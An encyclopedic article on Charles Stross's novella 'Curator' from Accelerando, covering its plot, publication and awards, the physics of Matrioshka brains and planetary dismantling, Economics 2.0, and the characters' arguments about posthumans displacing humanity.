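# Charles Stross's "Curator": the Vile Offspring and the dismantling of the solar system

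## The story, its place in Accelerando and what happens in it

"Curator" is a long science fiction story by the British writer Charles Stross. The American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed it in December 2003, and it later became chapter seven of Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel about three generations of one family in the 21st century. By the time of "Curator", minds far cleverer than people are breaking up the inner planets to build computers, and some of the still recognisably human have moved to the outer solar system. A starship returns after 28 years. Its crew expected to arrive at Jupiter but end up in a floating city on Saturn, where the captain's mother is waiting for her, along with a son the captain has never met, who is suing her.

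Stross uses many technical terms and explains few of them. The Singularity is the point at which minds greater than human begin to drive technical change faster than people can follow. An upload is a person running as software copied from a brain. To fork is to split off a running copy of oneself, also called a ghost, which may later merge back with whatever it has learned. Computronium is matter rearranged to do as much computing as its mass allows. A Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a set of computer shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Posthumans are minds that descend from humans or were built by them, and that have changed too much to count as ordinary humanity. The Vile Offspring is a hostile nickname for the posthumans who take over the inner system. In "Curator" only Pamela, the captain's mother, uses the nickname,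 and only once, but by the next chapter it is the usual term for them.

### Publication

*Asimov's* ran nine linked stories about the family, from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in the October/November issue of 2004. "Curator" is the seventh, published eight months after "Nightfall", which ends with the starship on its way home, and nine months before "Elector", which picks up the same characters on Saturn. Locus's index for 2004 describes "Survivor" as "drawn from the novel", so by then Stross was probably taking stories from the book rather than building the book from stories. Stross writes in the acknowledgements that the book took him five years, a personal record, and thanks Gardner Dozois, who edited *Asimov's* at the time, and his colleague Sheila Williams. Ace Books published *Accelerando* on 5 July 2005. Kirkus Reviews called it a "fix-up novel", meaning a book that joins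 up stories already in print. Quotations from "Curator" follow the 2005 text, which Stross released under a Creative Commons licence; the magazine wording may differ.

The novel won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, which the magazine's readers vote on, and the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Charles Stross* page also lists it as shortlisted for the Hugo, the Arthur C. Clarke Award and several others. "Curator" did less well on its own, with no Hugo or Nebula nomination, although four of the book's other stories ("Lobsters", "Halo", "Nightfall" and "Elector") were Hugo nominees. It came eighth among novellas in the *Asimov's* readers' poll and ninth in the Locus poll, out of the nineteen listed on the database's *Locus Awards 2004* page. The database lists two nominations for the story, but only because it counts these poll placings.

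At roughly 22,000 words, the book chapter of "Curator" is a novella under the Hugo rules, which set the range at 17,500 to 40,000 words. Locus also lists the magazine version as a novella, though some readers call the story a novelette.

### The family before the story opens

The first three chapters follow Manfred Macx, who invents business schemes and gives them away, and Pamela, the accountant who marries him and later pursues him for back taxes. Their daughter Amber grows up with Pamela. In her early teens she escapes to Jupiter through a legal trick devised by Manfred and his second wife, Annette, and makes herself queen of a tiny state there, the Ring Imperium. Meanwhile Aineko, the family's robot cat, has become at least as intelligent as a human being and decodes an alien signal. The signal leads to the router, an alien network node near a brown dwarf about three light-years away.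 Amber and some sixty others upload copies of themselves into the *Field Circus*, a starship the size of a tin can that rides on laser light, while their originals stay behind. On the far side of the router the travellers find a Matrioshka brain whose builders have disappeared, leaving self-aware corporations and scavengers that use newcomers as currency. They get out by promising passage to one of the inhabitants, the Slug, a financial scam that has become conscious and hides from its creditors in the shape of an animal.

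### The diversion and the lawsuit

"Curator" begins with eighteen-year-old Sirhan al-Khurasani at the rim of a lily-pad city, a habitat that hangs under a bag of hot hydrogen in Saturn's upper atmosphere. He is watching the *Field Circus* brake into orbit and wondering how his mother, Amber, will take the news that she is bankrupt. The story is set in about the 2070s. Stross places it in the eighth decade of the millennium, but he also has the Worlds' Fair of 2074 still a decade or more away. Sirhan is the curator of the title, and his museum is the Boston Museum of Science, which was shipped from Earth and set on the city's only hill.

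Pamela soon joins him. She is over eighty, has refused every treatment that would keep her young, and has made the journey frozen in a container. She wants revenge on the daughter who ran away from her. Sirhan, a historian, wants the ship because it has travelled where no human observer had been before.

The crew know none of this. They live in simulations on board, where one of them, Boris, has taken the body of a velociraptor. They cannot work out why the lasers that should be powering their trip shut off, or why the only messages from home are slow plain text telling them to set course for Saturn. Someone suggests flying on to another star, but Pierre, the navigator and Amber's lover, explains why they can't. A light sail brakes by cutting part of itself loose as a mirror, which reflects the laser beam back at the ship. The *Field Circus* dropped half its sail to stop at the router and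 half of the remainder to stop at Saturn. If it made another cut to get under way, it would not have enough sail left to stop at the new star.

The Amber on the ship is a copy, and she also faces a lawsuit over the debts of the original. The flesh-and-blood Amber stayed at home, married Sadeq, an Iranian theologian, had a son with him, went bankrupt and died. (A copy of Sadeq is also on the ship, and he is as startled by this as she is.) The law now makes "the undead" jointly liable for the debts of their other incarnations. It was meant to stop people from killing themselves for a while to escape bankruptcy, but it also applies to returning uploads.

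Relativity makes Amber's debt worse. The lien on her assets runs on subjective time, the time she has lived through, starting about nineteen months after launch. Because the ship travelled fast enough to slow its clocks, she has not yet lived long enough for the claim to expire. But the interest compounds on the calendar at home, where 28 years have passed, under a rule meant to stop debtors from using relativity as a way out. Sirhan is asking for nearly twenty years of child maintenance, and in theory he now owns the ship several times over. The ship weighs less than twenty kilograms and is the only thing she has.

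### What happened while the ship was away

Stross covers the missing decades in a series of captioned family snapshots. The Ring Imperium had always imported brainpower in exchange for energy. Then the inner system switched to Economics 2.0, which allocates resources better than markets do but excludes unaltered people. Amber and Sadeq were ruined because they were slow to follow. By then the Pierre who had stayed at home had died by suicide, and Amber had decided not to tell those aboard the ship.

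Amber and Sadeq had Sirhan partly to add a citizen to a shrinking kingdom. They were poor parents. Amber repeatedly forked the boy to try out different upbringings, so he remembers being a goatherd in ancient Egypt and a child in 1950s Iowa. In the snapshots he lives a dozen lives in ten years, but Sirhan tells Pamela that he went from two to seventeen several hundred times, and that his mother never realised he was keeping a journal of it all. Pamela paid for him to leave. The marriage broke up, and Sadeq joined a sect in the far outer system to wait for better times. Amber's debts were legally attached to her identity, so she gave up her personality to a commune in exchange for a clean break, which is what the other characters mean when they say she died.

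### New bodies

The ship then receives an offer of new bodies for everyone aboard. Amber assumes that her father Manfred's old trust fund is paying, but Annette later tells her that he has spent everything he had. Sirhan hopes his party will reveal who the benefactor is. Stross never makes clear who it was.

The city grows the passengers' bodies in tanks in the museum. It builds the skeletons first, then seeds them with artificial stem cells that follow stored instructions and have specks of computronium in place of nuclei. Ordinary nuclei gradually replace these tiny processors except in the nervous system, where the processors remain to write each passenger's mind into the synapses. The first passengers are ready for that step after eleven days.

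Finding a body for the Slug is harder, because the animal it pretends to be evolved in superheated steam at thirty atmospheres. Aineko offers its cat body to the Slug and says it has been designing a new one for itself. The rest of the story depends on this swap, which almost nobody on Saturn knows about.

Amber wakes in the museum at midnight, naked and coughing up blue mist, next to an orang-utan. The ape is Annette, who likes to use that kind of body in low gravity. She tells Amber about the party Sirhan is planning and about Pamela, who means to die on Saturn and make her family feel guilty for it. She also tells her about the bailiffs, self-directing companies that have bought the dead Amber's business debts and are waiting around Jupiter with equipment for extracting the contents of her head.

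### The banquet and the bailiffs

Sirhan holds his reception inside the rib cage of a mounted *Argentinosaurus*. When Amber demands to know what he wants from her, he stammers that he had to stop her from going to the inner system because "They'll eat you alive down there." Annette's warning supports his claim about the danger. His motives seem less honorable in the opening scenes, where he gloats over his mother's assets and wants to be sure everything is in order "when the bailiffs go in to repossess Amber's mind". Some of the change seems to come from meeting Amber, who is younger than the mother he resents and in love with a different man. He also needs the family for a business, an archive of human lives, which he pitches while the guests argue over what has gone wrong nearer the sun.

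A false dawn interrupts them, caused by the drive of a spacecraft coming out of orbit. Pamela announces that the bailiffs have given the city five kiloseconds, a little under an hour and a half, to surrender everything. But in a video message, a man in a patched space suit, slurring his words, says that the city can keep Amber if it hands over her cat. Sirhan points out that the man is a fake, because the ship braked at ninety gravities for almost half a minute, which would have crushed a human body. The beings aboard are "limited liability companies" that have learned to imitate people.

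The bailiffs are after Aineko because of an old rumour. Some of Amber's creditors reasoned that nobody would stake so much on a voyage to the router without inside information, and decided that the cat might be the key to hidden bank accounts. If the city refuses, they can turn their drive flame on it and rupture the cells that hold it up.

Amber and Pierre consider giving them what they ask for. The creature in the cat's body is the Slug, a parasite that preys on systems like Economics 2.0, and Amber compares it to a pyramid scheme crossed with an advance-fee fraud. Pierre says it must agree first, but the cat vanishes before they can ask. City, the software that runs the habitat, cannot see the cat because Manfred has broken into its security. He has been present since the first page as a flock of passenger pigeons, with one mind spread across the birds, and has spent much of that time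 leaving droppings on his grandson's lawns. He tells them that Pamela has left with the cat in the museum's Mercury capsule, a one-person American spacecraft from the early 1960s, which she has fitted with a hydrogen balloon.

### Pamela's death

Amber assumes that her mother is about to betray her. Over a video link, Pamela explains that she knows what is sitting on her lap and means to deliver it to the bailiffs a long way from the city, before they find out that it isn't Aineko. She says she learned about the passenger through a back door she planted in the cat years ago. She says she used the Thompson hack, which involves tampering with the compiler (the program that turns source code into working software) so that an inspection of the source shows nothing wrong. Aineko, now in an ape's body, scoffs and says it regularly rebuilds its own software with a compiler it made itself. Stross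 doesn't settle which claim is true, though Pamela did find out from somebody.

Amber tells Pamela there is still time to turn back. Pamela replies that growing old to make her daughter feel guilty was stupid and not subtle enough, and that a heroic sacrifice would work much better. She is more or less joking, and then orders Amber not to feel guilty: "This isn't about you, this is about me." The link fails while she is dictating an insult for Manfred. Soon after, a double flash lights up the city and a mushroom cloud of methane rises out of Saturn's atmosphere.

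The characters can only estimate what the Slug achieved. Amber estimates that if it talked its way past the bailiffs' defences and reached their communications link before they could destroy themselves, it would need sixty-four doublings, plus about six hours for signals to cross the solar system. Aineko predicts "a market bubble and crash within twelve hours". The chapter ends before those hours are up, with Amber asking whom she will kick against now and the pigeons gone silent.

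If the crash came, it did not stop the demolition. When "Elector" opens more than ten years later, the inner planets are gone or going, refugees are pouring into Saturn's cities, and escape has become an election issue. Amber is running for the assembly on a promise to build a starship and evacuate everyone before the Vile Offspring turn them into computronium, which she thinks will take a billion seconds at most, or about 32 years. In "Curator" escape is a fallback in Sirhan's business pitch. He could move his archive to a comet, where he already has agents at work, and carry billions of evacuees in it. The family has gathered for other reasons. Amber's crew are on Saturn because Sirhan had their ship diverted and they could not afford to go anywhere else, and her relatives have come for a party.

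## How the planets are taken apart and how people lose their place

Early in "Curator", Stross interrupts the plot to describe the state of the solar system, which is the starting point for all the characters' later arguments. Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon are well on the way to disintegration. Machines lift the rock into orbit and turn it into computronium, which is approaching a density of one bit of information per atom. The power comes from free-flying thermoelectric generators, which turn heat into electricity and crowd so thickly around the Sun's poles that it looks like a ball of fuzzy red wool. Earth is still whole, "preserved for now" like a historic building in an industrial park. Work has also begun on the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, but the planets themselves will take thousands of years.

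Manfred once wanted something like this. In "Lobsters", the novel's first chapter, he complains that the solar system is "dumb all over" and calls for people to dismantle the Moon and Mars and build shells of computers from the pieces. *A Book*, a review of the novel, opens with this speech. Manfred wanted to reconfigure the planets "for our own use", but some sixty years later somebody is reconfiguring them for a purpose other than his.

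### How a Matrioshka brain works

Harvard Energy Journal Club's *Dyson Spheres and Other Megastructures* (2023) traces the idea of enclosing a star to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). The physicist Freeman Dyson took up the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), and the blog post *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* reprints the main passage. Dyson calculated that an industry growing by 1 per cent a year would be about a trillion times larger after 3,000 years, far too large for one planet. But Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would make a shell two or three metres thick, with room for people and all the machinery needed to use the sunlight.

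Dyson's shell would have to stay in thermal balance with its star, giving off as heat whatever energy it took in as light, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. Dyson wanted astronomers to look for that heat, while the nanotechnologist Robert Bradbury, in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), wanted to compute with it. According to Darling's *Matrioshka brain*, Bradbury also coined that name.

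In Bradbury's design, the innermost shell of processors computes using sunlight and gives off heat at a lower temperature. The next shell out runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outwards. Each shell uses up a drop in temperature but no energy is lost, so the outermost shell radiates as many watts as the Sun puts in. *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a 1999 mailing-list post, estimates that a single shell could use about 30 per cent of the Sun's energy and a nest of them 80 to 90 per cent. The list belonged to the Extropians, a group of futurists who hoped to outgrow human limits through technology.

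Heat also determines where each shell goes. Signals take longer to cross a bigger shell, so each one should orbit as close to the star as it can without melting. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, another post from the same year, lists possible materials from titanium carbide and diamond to silicon and organic compounds. The outermost shell would be nearly as cold as empty space.

Much of the story's geography follows from this design. Thinking is fastest near the Sun, where there is most power and the delays are shortest, so nearly everyone wants to be there. Saturn is about eighty light-minutes out, so anyone there who sends a question to the inner system waits more than two and a half hours for an answer. That would feel like months to a mind that runs thousands of times faster than a human one. Stross writes that only "bourgeois isolationists and reclusive weirdoes" would choose to live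 there.

Stross gives a Matrioshka brain less capacity than the futurists do. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* estimates that one would have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the whole human population. In "Elector", the finished version has as much brainpower as a planet of six billion people around every star in the Milky Way. The galaxy has a few hundred billion stars, so Stross's estimate is thousands of times lower.

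### What the energy allows

Stross gives no calculations for the demolition. The energy needed to pull a planet apart against its own gravity is roughly 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius, treating the planet as a ball of uniform density. The Sun puts out 3.83 × 10²⁶ joules a second, a figure that Harvard Energy Journal Club takes from NASA. Dividing the energy needed by the Sun's output gives the shortest time in which sunlight could supply enough energy to dismantle the planet.

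| Body | Energy to pull it apart (joules) | Equal to the Sun's whole output for |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3½ hours |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 7 days |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years |

These are lower limits. Real planets are densest in the middle, which makes them harder to take apart, and no builder could catch all the Sun's light or use it without waste. The figures also leave out the energy needed to move the rock and make it into computers. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would take 800 years of sunlight, nearly five times the figure here, but he used a round power of ten and included the energy needed to rearrange the material.

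Dismantling the rocky planets takes decades in the story, although enough sunlight to power the work would arrive in days, so the time must go on building machines, moving material and getting rid of heat. Taking Earth apart would need little more energy than taking Venus apart, so if Earth survives in "Curator", it is because the builders have chosen to leave it. By "Elector" they seem to be changing their minds. The half-built shells block enough light to starve Earth's plants, a web of space elevators surrounds the equator, and people expect the Offspring to use the planet to fill a gap in the structure. Stross says that over half the planetary mass inside the asteroid belt has already become processors, which is about right, since the four bodies they started with weigh almost exactly as much as Earth.

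Stross's "thousands of years" fits Jupiter reasonably well, but not Saturn. If the builders used a twelfth of the Sun's output, dismantling Jupiter would take about 2,000 years and Saturn about 220. Amber's deadline in "Elector", a billion seconds at most, is also possible, although dismantling all of Saturn in that time would take nearly three-fifths of the Sun's output.

The cities would be destroyed long before the planet was fully dismantled. If the builders took a thousand years to dismantle Saturn and wasted only 1 per cent of the energy as heat at the cloud tops, the clouds would have to reach about 2,000°C to radiate that heat, which is hot enough to melt iron. People would have to leave when the work began. So Saturn is a refuge only as long as nobody nearer the Sun wants it, and its rings already have what Stross calls "a disturbingly organized fractal structure".

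### The lily-pad cities

Hardly anyone wants Saturn for now. Stross writes that without the floating cities it would be useless except as a store of fusion fuel for when the Sun burns out.

Saturn's atmosphere is mostly hydrogen, and no gas is lighter than hydrogen, so a balloon floats there only if the gas inside is hotter than the gas outside. Each city sits in a transparent sphere kilometres across, with a shell of reinforced diamond beneath the gas bag. Gravity at that height is slightly stronger than on Earth. A contractor for the 2074 Worlds' Fair planted the first seeds, and several hundred cities have grown by the time of the story. Each takes months to build, but the number grows exponentially, and within a couple of decades they should cover most of the planet. Stross expects that to give people nearly a hundred times the surface area of Earth. (Saturn's average radius gives a figure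 of about 84 times.) Growth will slow near the end, when the cities have to extract scarce heavier elements from deep in the atmosphere.

By "Elector" the cities have joined up into slabs the size of continents, and Manfred puts the population at six million.

### Economics 2.0

Most people in the story lose their livelihoods long before anyone takes their planet. Stross describes this change in four steps, scattered across remarks by the narrator and by characters with something to sell.

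The process begins when new minds deep in the inner solar system work out Economics 2.0, a theory of wealth that allocates resources better than the market. A market discovers what works by letting companies start up and fail, which is slow and wasteful. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change will improve even though a much better one exists. Economics 2.0 avoids both problems, and those who adopt it "trade optimally with each other". Stross names its machinery the Accelerated Salesman Infrastructure, probably a joke about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route around a set of cities.

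Stross never gives the algorithm behind Economics 2.0. He comes closest to explaining it in "Elector", when Aineko complains about it to Sirhan. Ordinary money stands in for goods, and an option, the right to buy or sell something later, is a further step removed. Economics 2.0 replaces both with an elaborate structure of data about what each party wants and how much each values its own experiences. Aineko thinks this makes every such deal untrustworthy.

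Next, latecomers go bankrupt. Each new member makes the system more useful to the others, so its growth accelerates, and those still outside have fewer and fewer trading partners. Amber and Sadeq hesitate. Sadeq is trying to reconcile the system with two contracts used in Islamic finance, *murabaha* (a sale at an agreed mark-up) and *mudaraba* (a partnership that shares profits), while the old economy collapses.

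Even people who upload themselves eventually lose out. At the banquet Sirhan explains that the first uploaded entrepreneurs did well because they could copy themselves to fill all the computronium available and could run faster than real time. But a thousand copies of one person are still one kind of worker, and once there were enough of them, their labour became what he calls "a permanently deflating commodity". The new economy rewards originality, and Sirhan says evolution made people conservative because that served them best in a world that seldom changed. Retraining doesn't help. "You can't retrain as a seagull," he tells Pierre, and an unaltered human cannot even understand how to invest under Economics 2.0.

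The last option is to alter the mind, which some people evidently try. Sirhan explains the slurred speech in the bailiffs' video as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder that he calls a common side effect of shoddy treatments for working in the new economy. Successful alteration is arguably worse. Extensions that let a person take full advantage of Economics 2.0 break up the continuous story that makes up a conscious life and replace it with a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. What remains may get rich, but according to Sirhan it "isn't a conscious human being in any recognizable sense".

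Sirhan's account should be treated with caution because he gives it while pitching a business that depends on its being true. But Pierre replies that the crew saw something similar beyond the router. And according to an official guide for newcomers to Saturn, included in "Elector", nobody can take a real part in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

According to the guide, Saturn still runs on money, or "Economics 1.0", and gives its people free food, air, power, housing and monster trucks. It is richer than any society the newcomers can remember, but a poor backwater compared with its neighbours. Life is harsher closer to the Sun, where Sirhan expects that a pauper could not afford extra copies of himself and would be at the mercy of predatory group minds.

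"Elector" also tells some of what followed Pamela's sacrifice. The Slug did get loose in the system, which had to mutate in an arms race against it, but this did not make room for people again. Ten years on, they use "Economics 2.0" as a vague name for any dealings they can't follow.

### Why the bailiffs are companies

Pamela says of the old days, "Corporations were just things that did as we told them," but by the 2070s some of them act independently. Her former husband, Manfred, helped to bring this about. In "Troubadour", the second chapter, he sets up companies whose officers and shareholders are other companies and whose regulations are written as computer code. The law already lets a company own property, make contracts and sue, so once software can make all its decisions, it can operate without people.

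Sirhan says the bailiffs have had various patches for ethics and business practice, but he thinks their origins still show. They close their accounts every hour, whereas human companies inherited a yearly cycle that he says suited the harvests of Sumerian peasants. The bailiffs also act within the law. Buying a legal system off the shelf is so easy that hardly anyone bothers to break the law, and the bailiffs may well be using a cheap one left over from Amber's kingdom.

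They want money, which under their system is "quantized originality", anything new that lets one mind outmanoeuvre another. This is why they would rather have the cat than Amber. She owes the debt, but her mind is 28 years out of date, and Sirhan supposes they would regard it as stale food. He says they think the cat has something, though he doesn't say what. Their desire for novelty also makes them easy for the Slug to exploit, because it really is new to them.

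Later, on Saturn, the guide for newcomers permits most things between consenting adults of any species but bans forming limited liability companies, with a cross-reference to its entry on the Singularity. It lists contracts with anyone running Economics 2.0 as legal but stupid, along with buying bridges.

### Who the Vile Offspring are

The name Pamela uses at the banquet reverses an older one. The Extropians, she says, called the posthumans "mind children". The phrase comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, compares the progress of machines to evolution. He ranks the best robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates, expects them to match reptiles after a thousandfold increase in computer power, and thinks that within about fifty years they could learn as mammals do. He regarded such machines as humanity's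 heirs and was not troubled that they would outgrow their parents. Pamela, whose own daughter ran away from her, keeps the family metaphor but uses it to accuse the posthumans of something close to ethnic cleansing.

The nickname "Vile Offspring" covers many species in "Curator". Stross counts about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species in the solar system, made up of posthumans, AIs that organised themselves, and animals with upgraded brains. Self-directing companies and group minds compete alongside them. In "Elector", the politician Gianni says the posthumans "were never really human to begin with", but in the earlier chapter some of them plainly began as people. His claim may be truer of the later generation, which the narrator calls less openly hostile but much more alien than the minds of the 2050s and 2070s.

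The Offspring send reconstructions of dead people to Saturn. They start with a person's writings and a genome worked out from the descendants of relatives, then search for a mind that would have written the same words. They simulate that mind's life and transmit it to charities on Saturn, which grow it a body. According to the guide, any memory of dying is a fabrication, because the arrivals have never been alive before. Their memories have gaps, and they have no claim to the original's property. One arrival, a writer from Rhode Island called Howard who seems to expect people to sprout tentacles, is evidently a reconstruction of H. P. Lovecraft.

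Nobody on Saturn knows why the Offspring do this. The guide suggests historical research, role-playing, revenge or some kind of economic forgery. The narrator wonders whether they got the idea from a church mentioned in "Curator", which wants to simulate every possible human being so that each has a chance to be saved. Amber first speaks of about a thousand arrivals a day, but the rate soon reaches roughly one a second, or 86,400 a day. If it rises again, the cities won't be able to check all the arrivals safely.

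Investigators have found signs of tampering in some refugees' minds, and Amber comes to suspect that some of the reconstructed dead work like antibodies, sent to split the people of Saturn into factions that will destroy each other. The Offspring may not be doing this deliberately. Stross compares humans to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons and live inside a host whose immune system attacks intruders without the host thinking about them. Amber admits that the Offspring may not remember that people exist.

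Sirhan learns from Aineko that the Vile Offspring are also sending a starship to bring something back from the router, and Manfred has heard rumours that they are tampering with space-time to get around the physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold. In "Survivor", the last chapter, some of the refugees live around the brown dwarf that the *Field Circus* once visited.

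## What the characters think people should do

The guests at Sirhan's banquet quarrel, but none of them thinks that unaltered people can earn a living near the Sun, and none proposes to fight the posthumans. They disagree about what happened to the people who lost and what the rest should do now. Pamela says she lived through the takeover, Sirhan grew up in a kingdom that it bankrupted, and Amber has seen what became of another civilisation after a similar takeover.

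### Pamela and the duty to make way

When Sirhan explains the ruin of the uploads as a matter of economics, Pamela says that it wasn't so bloodless at the time. She calls it ethnic cleansing. The powerful, she says, decide that some group is worth little and crowd it into a ghetto with limited resources, then decide that even those resources aren't worth spending and that "bullets are cheaper than bread". She remembers compulsory conversions and people starving among plenty.

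This is a serious answer to the idea that people simply priced themselves out of work. A side that controls nearly everything can harm people without hating them, if it values them at less than the cost of supporting them. That cost was low, since even Saturn, a poor backwater, feeds and houses people for free. Amber says the comparison is crazy. Donna, the ship's archivist, asks her when human history has been anything else.

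Pamela gives no places or numbers, though, and Stross doesn't give a death toll. In "Curator", he puts the population of the solar system at about eleven billion people, "in various states of life and undeath". In "Elector", he puts it at either six or sixty billion, depending on who counts as a person. The two figures don't cover the same things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of deaths.

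Her complaint is also hard to reconcile with her strong belief that wanting to live forever is immoral. Over dinner she tells Sirhan that the old use up resources that younger people need, and that even uploads will eventually run out of storage. She believes in duty, "the obligation to make way for the new". Later she adds that anyone who lives forever never gets to meet their maker, though she isn't sure who that would be. She thinks she believes in God, but she also thinks the universe is probably a simulation, in which case dying might be like waking up as someone bigger.

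Her complaint about the posthumans seems to conflict with her view that the old must make way for the new, but she has a partial defence. She tells Sirhan that she isn't judging him and that prolonging life is wrong for her, so people take on this duty freely, whereas a ghetto is forced on them. The old also owe this duty to the young, and the posthumans push out both. A grandmother who dies to make room for her grandchildren achieves nothing if the posthumans take that room.

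But at dinner she had called the wish to live forever "monstrously egotistical", a judgement on everyone who has it, because other people could put the resources to better use. The posthumans could say the same about her grandchildren. She needs to explain why a grandchild is a rightful heir and a posthuman isn't, but she never does, even though she admits that the posthumans are family when she insults them as the Vile Offspring.

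Annette, who has known Pamela for decades, thinks the principle is partly a cover for spite and that Pamela is afraid of dying. Pamela has no plan of her own for anyone else. At the banquet she supports Sirhan's plan, warning Amber that the family will go extinct without it, although she refuses to have a backup of herself.

### Sirhan's archive

Sirhan tells Pierre that reversibility, the power to go back and choose again, is the only commodity sure to gain value with time. He uses Pierre as an example, because the Pierre on the ship never experienced whatever drove the Pierre at home to suicide.

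To sell this commodity, Sirhan has turned the museum's structural supports into a memory store of about a billion avabits. (An avabit is Avogadro's number of bits, roughly 6 × 10²³.) He says it could hold everything the population of twentieth-century Earth sensed and remembered. That capacity seems more than enough, since it would give each of ten billion people nearly thirty trillion bits for every second of a seventy-year life.

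His first product would help people retrain. Copies of a customer would enter simulated worlds that run faster than real time, spend years there learning different skills, and then return to be compared against market demand. The customer would then decide which version should live in the real world. Amber's original did something like this to Sirhan when he was a child, and he still resents it, but his customers would be volunteers.

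Sirhan's own account of the early uploads explains why searching through all the lives a person might lead won't work near the Sun. Copying themselves didn't save the uploads, because every copy was still human. The search would find the best human version of a person, but that version would still be of no use in Economics 2.0. Sirhan seems to know this, since he offers the service to human-equivalent minds. It might still help people on Saturn, who work for ordinary money.

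"Elector" tests the idea on a small scale. At a party, a copy of Sirhan and a copy of Rita, a historian, spend about six months of simulated time together and become lovers. Sirhan is horrified, puts his copy's memories into cold storage and walks out on her. He apologises only after taking the memories back, and the two later marry. The simulation predicted the match correctly, but Sirhan couldn't use the prediction until he accepted that the simulated man was himself.

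In the long run Sirhan wants to corner what he calls the history futures market, and he argues from the fossil record. Palaeontologists in the story know of about 50,000 prehistoric species, but some thirty million were alive at any one time, with a complete turnover every five million years. He concludes that only one species in a million has left a trace. (His own figures give about one in 70,000 over the roughly 600 million years of animal life. For one in a million, life would have to be older than the Earth.) He says the record of human history is even worse. He thinks a complete record of human experience would give people something to trade with minds that "barely remember us", and a chance to live again in the far future.

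It is unclear why those minds would pay for the archive. Economics 2.0 rewards originality, and Sirhan says that people have little of it. He can take some encouragement from "Elector", where the Offspring spend a great deal of computing power on reconstructing the dead, so something about human lives must interest them. But by then a gram of their processors needs only a few minutes to run through every life a given person might have led, so they don't need Sirhan for variety. They can't calculate which of those lives really happened, but the archive is valuable only to a buyer who cares about that, as a collector cares whether a signature is genuine. Sirhan also gives no reason why such a buyer would pay for something it could take.

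If nobody buys the archive, it can become a lifeboat. Sirhan would load it onto a comet and run the passengers much slower than real time until they found somewhere to settle. Boris says the plan doesn't sound good to him.

### Amber's life cycle of civilisations

Amber bases her argument on the dead Matrioshka brain her crew found beyond the router. She sets it out at the banquet and returns to it on the last page, just after her mother's death.

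Life produces intelligence, she says, and intelligence turns all the matter around its star into computers. The minds in those computers stay at home, because anyone who leaves gives up fast connections and most of the available company. Travel becomes less attractive as the computing power at home grows. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-way message would seem to take over four million years.

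So the minds compete for what they have. Eventually this produces Economics 2.0 or some successor to it, which consumes the conscious beings who started it or uses them as currency. Amber's crew found only unconscious processes, running slower and slower as they traded storage space for processing power. By her account, a civilisation can die without anyone making a mistake, just as an ageing star like the Sun swells into a red giant and ends any life in the zone where water used to be liquid.

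This also answers the Fermi paradox, the question of why nobody has seen any aliens when the galaxy is so old and so large. In Amber's account there have been plenty of aliens, but the most capable ones never go anywhere and don't last.

Amber's answer is incomplete. A single civilisation that kept expanding could fill the galaxy, so the rule can't have many exceptions, yet somebody built the routers, which copy themselves and spread from one brown dwarf to the next. Her answer is also better at explaining why aliens don't visit than why astronomers can't detect them, since even a dead Matrioshka brain would keep giving off its star's heat as long as its shells held together. And she has examined only one dead civilisation, from a neglected corner of its network.

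Amber is hopeful because she thinks some civilisations have survived, including one in the halo of the Andromeda galaxy and perhaps the builders of the routers. In her view, an economy becomes dangerous to its makers when its efficiency exceeds "their ability to invent new wealth". If they can't create anything new, an economy that keeps getting better at allocating resources will eventually treat the people as resources too. She infers that the survivors found a way to keep inventing, and thinks people should look for them.

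She offers no evidence for the survivors' inventiveness. In "Elector" Manfred at least has evidence that somebody is out there. Waste heat is coming from whole clusters of galaxies beyond the Boötes void, a vast, nearly empty region of space, and the stars in the nearest cluster look as if someone has been mining them. One of his allies says this won't convince most people. Sirhan thinks the router network is an accident of evolution and that there are no alien superintelligences.

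### Where they part

Annette says Pamela can't admit that her identity is "a variable, not a constant". Sirhan, unlike Pamela, believes that "the more people you are, the more you know who you are." Amber, who is a copy herself, tells Sirhan that she isn't his mother, so she accepts that copies of one person can become different people. But she and Sirhan both think there is a limit to how much a person can change, since they believe that Economics 2.0 puts an end to conscious people. Pamela sets the limit much earlier, at the first backup.

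They differ more sharply about whether the posthumans have any reason to keep people. Pamela sees none. Sirhan thinks he can give them one by selling them history, but Amber's theory is that the posthumans' own economy will destroy them, which would leave nobody in the far future to buy the archive. Sirhan says her account sounds plausible and that he had thought this outcome unlikely, but he makes his pitch anyway.

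As for escape, Pamela doesn't want it for herself, while the other two assume that distance would be enough. Manfred questions that in "Elector".

### The election

By then, people who are paying attention expect to leave, but the parties disagree about when to go and how far. Amber represents the accelerationistas, who want to upload everyone onto a fleet of tiny starships and settle around an empty brown dwarf. The time-binders, or conservationists, want to stay on Saturn until the Offspring come for it, then move gradually out to the Kuiper belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune. Sirhan sides with them at first.

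Manfred dislikes both plans. He doesn't want to live on a remote snowball if the neighbours might reinvent Stalinism. He says Amber's colonists would be building runaway minds again within a couple of billion seconds (about sixty years) of arriving. "We carry the seeds of a singularity with us wherever we go," he says, and he thinks people who cut those seeds out would no longer be human.

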